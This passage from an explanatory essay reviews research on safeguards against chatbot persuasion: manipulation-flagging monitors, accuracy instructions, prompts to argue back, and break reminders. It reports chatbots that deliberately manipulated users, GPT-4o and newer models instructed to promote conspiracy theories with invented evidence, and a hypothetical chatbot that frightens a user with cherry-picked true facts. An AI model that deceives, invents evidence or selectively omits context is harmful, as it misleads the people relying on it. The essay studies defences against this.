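*Whale You Go Green?* cites evidence that a just-in-time warning reduced compliance, but this evidence comes from the AI Watchdog experiment, so it is not a second result. Smith and colleagues provide separate support. Their interface pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation and greatly reduced the chatbot's effect on people's beliefs. In both experiments, the chatbot was deliberately manipulating people. An alert would help the woman less if her chatbot had stated its false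 claim calmly and without manipulative tactics, because the second model would have to detect that the claim was false.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also point out that whoever controls the monitor could use it to steer the user, because it comments on another system's messages while she is reading them. The monitor must also read everything she writes, and this could reveal which users are easiest to influence. The researchers therefore recommend independent audits of the monitor and running it on the user's own device, although their prototype ran on a server.

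### Making the model more accurate

If chatbots persuade mainly through information, the most direct safeguard is to improve the information they give. This doesn't rely on users, who may be too tired, too trusting or too poorly informed to protect themselves.

Costello and colleagues tested this by changing the instructions to GPT-4o. In one study, they allowed it to lie while arguing for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. In another, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. They measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

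| Instruction | False claims when promoting the conspiracy | Rise in belief when promoting it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Accurate arguments only | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

The instruction cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by over 60% and had no detectable effect on its ability to correct them. Warnings to users have not had this selective effect. For example, the partisan warning that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made an accurate chatbot less effective at correcting false beliefs.

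Part of the improvement came from the model no longer doing what the researchers had told it to do. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy with accurate arguments, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. The average for the remaining 85.2% must then have been close to 8 points:

(0.852 × 7.8) − (0.148 × 14.4) ≈ 4.5

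Slightly less than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points therefore came from weaker persuasion in conversations where the model complied, and the rest came from conversations where it did not comply.

A rise of nearly 8 points from a model whose claims are mostly true is still substantial. Such a model could choose facts that look suspicious and leave out the context that explains them. Suppose the woman's chatbot wrote only that melatonin is a hormone, that the body makes its own, and that doctors sometimes taper people off other hormones slowly. This could frighten her into stopping, but a safeguard that checks claims one at a time would find nothing to correct because each claim is true.

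Models also differ greatly in how readily they mislead people. In another study, the researchers told four newer models to promote a conspiracy and let them invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy in most conversations, despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Companies have since replaced these models, but the comparison shows that developers can build a model to resist instructions to mislead, without relying on operators to ask for accuracy.

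Costello and colleagues also found that corrections worked. After the conversation, they told the people GPT-4o had misled about the deception and had the model rebut its false claims one by one. In the study that used a version without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. This is encouraging, but the correction came in the same session, from researchers who knew the model's claims were false. A company that discovered an error days later would have to identify everyone who had received it, and by then the woman might already have spent several nights without her pill.

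These studies tested one conversation per person, so they do not show whether an instruction to be accurate would still work after hundreds of messages. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. A chatbot could also avoid every false statement without being candid about the user's ideas, for example by praising a bad theory as thoughtful. A strict rule against falsehood would interfere with fantasy role-play, where the user wants the characters to believe in dragons.

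### Asking the user to disagree

Because there is evidence that people argue less with an AI, another possible safeguard is to invite them to argue more. Before users act on a chatbot's advice, they could be prompted to write down one reason it might be wrong. Tomaino and Jung found that people argued more with an AI they thought they could persuade, so the chatbot could also tell users that it revises its advice when they give it good reasons. This would have to be true, or the message would deceive users.

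Asking for the opposite case reduced bias in a 1984 study that did not involve chatbots. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with strong views on the death penalty evaluate studies about it. Participants were less biased when they had to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. Asking for the opposite case could be especially useful when user and chatbot agree, because neither would otherwise raise an objection.

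Asking users to list reasons to doubt a chatbot can also backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that they had seen the real outcome coming. They apparently took the difficulty of the task as a sign that there were few alternatives. Similarly, a user who knows little about hormones may fail to think of any reasons to doubt what a chatbot says about them and conclude that it must be right.

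Stating an opposing case has not been tested in long conversations with chatbots. The closest test is in AI Watchdog, where one group had to answer each alert in writing. The share of manipulative suggestions they followed was 9 percentage points higher than among people who could dismiss the alert. This difference could be due to chance, but the spread of the results makes it unlikely that requiring a reply lowered the share by more than about 1 point. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may use up attention that people need to scrutinise the message, although they did not measure attention. People could type anything to continue, and the prompts asked them to reconsider rather than argue the other side. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against compulsory typing than against stating an opposing case.

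Research on other kinds of AI advice is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites experiments in which people relied less on a computer's recommendation when they had to commit to their own judgement first. It also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three versions of this approach did not reduce bias in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In another experiment, people told sound arguments from unsound ones better when an AI framed its feedback as a question than when it explained the answer.

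Where the woman takes her objection also matters. If she types it into the same chat, the chatbot may respond with a mass of new statistics, as GPT-4 did with the consultants, or agree too easily, in which case she would learn nothing about melatonin. A prompt that sends her to a pharmacist or a medical website avoids both problems.

### What interruptions cost

People get used to notices. A nightly user in New York would see about 90 of them in three months, all with much the same message. Research on computer security warnings, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, has found that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, and that changing its appearance slows this decline. People are also more likely to disregard warnings that interrupt a task than ones that arrive at a quieter moment. A break prompt may therefore work better after a user has finished telling a story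 than halfway through it. But a company that can detect such moments could also use them to keep the user talking.

Safeguards also differ in how much they restrict an adult who knows what she is doing. She can close a notice in a second, but a forced stop after two hours would end a role-play she had looked forward to. The evidence that long sessions weaken resistance is not strong enough to justify forced stops for everyone. The case for them is stronger for children. There is also a stronger case for rules such as China's on letting people leave, because they restrict the company rather than the user.

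Break prompts may do the most harm to the people who use companion chatbots most. In experiments separate from the work on goodbyes, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness in the short term about as much as talking with another person. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, heavier users were lonelier at the end, though it is unclear whether heavier use made them lonelier or loneliness led them to use the chatbot more. A break prompt could lead one person to go to bed or see a friend, but leave another sitting alone.

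Letting users choose their own reminders in advance would avoid some of this. When installing the app, the woman could ask for a prompt at half past ten and a suggestion to check any advice about medicines. She would then see the interruption as part of her own plan. The drawback is that people who don't realize they lose track of time are probably less likely to set a limit than people who expect to.
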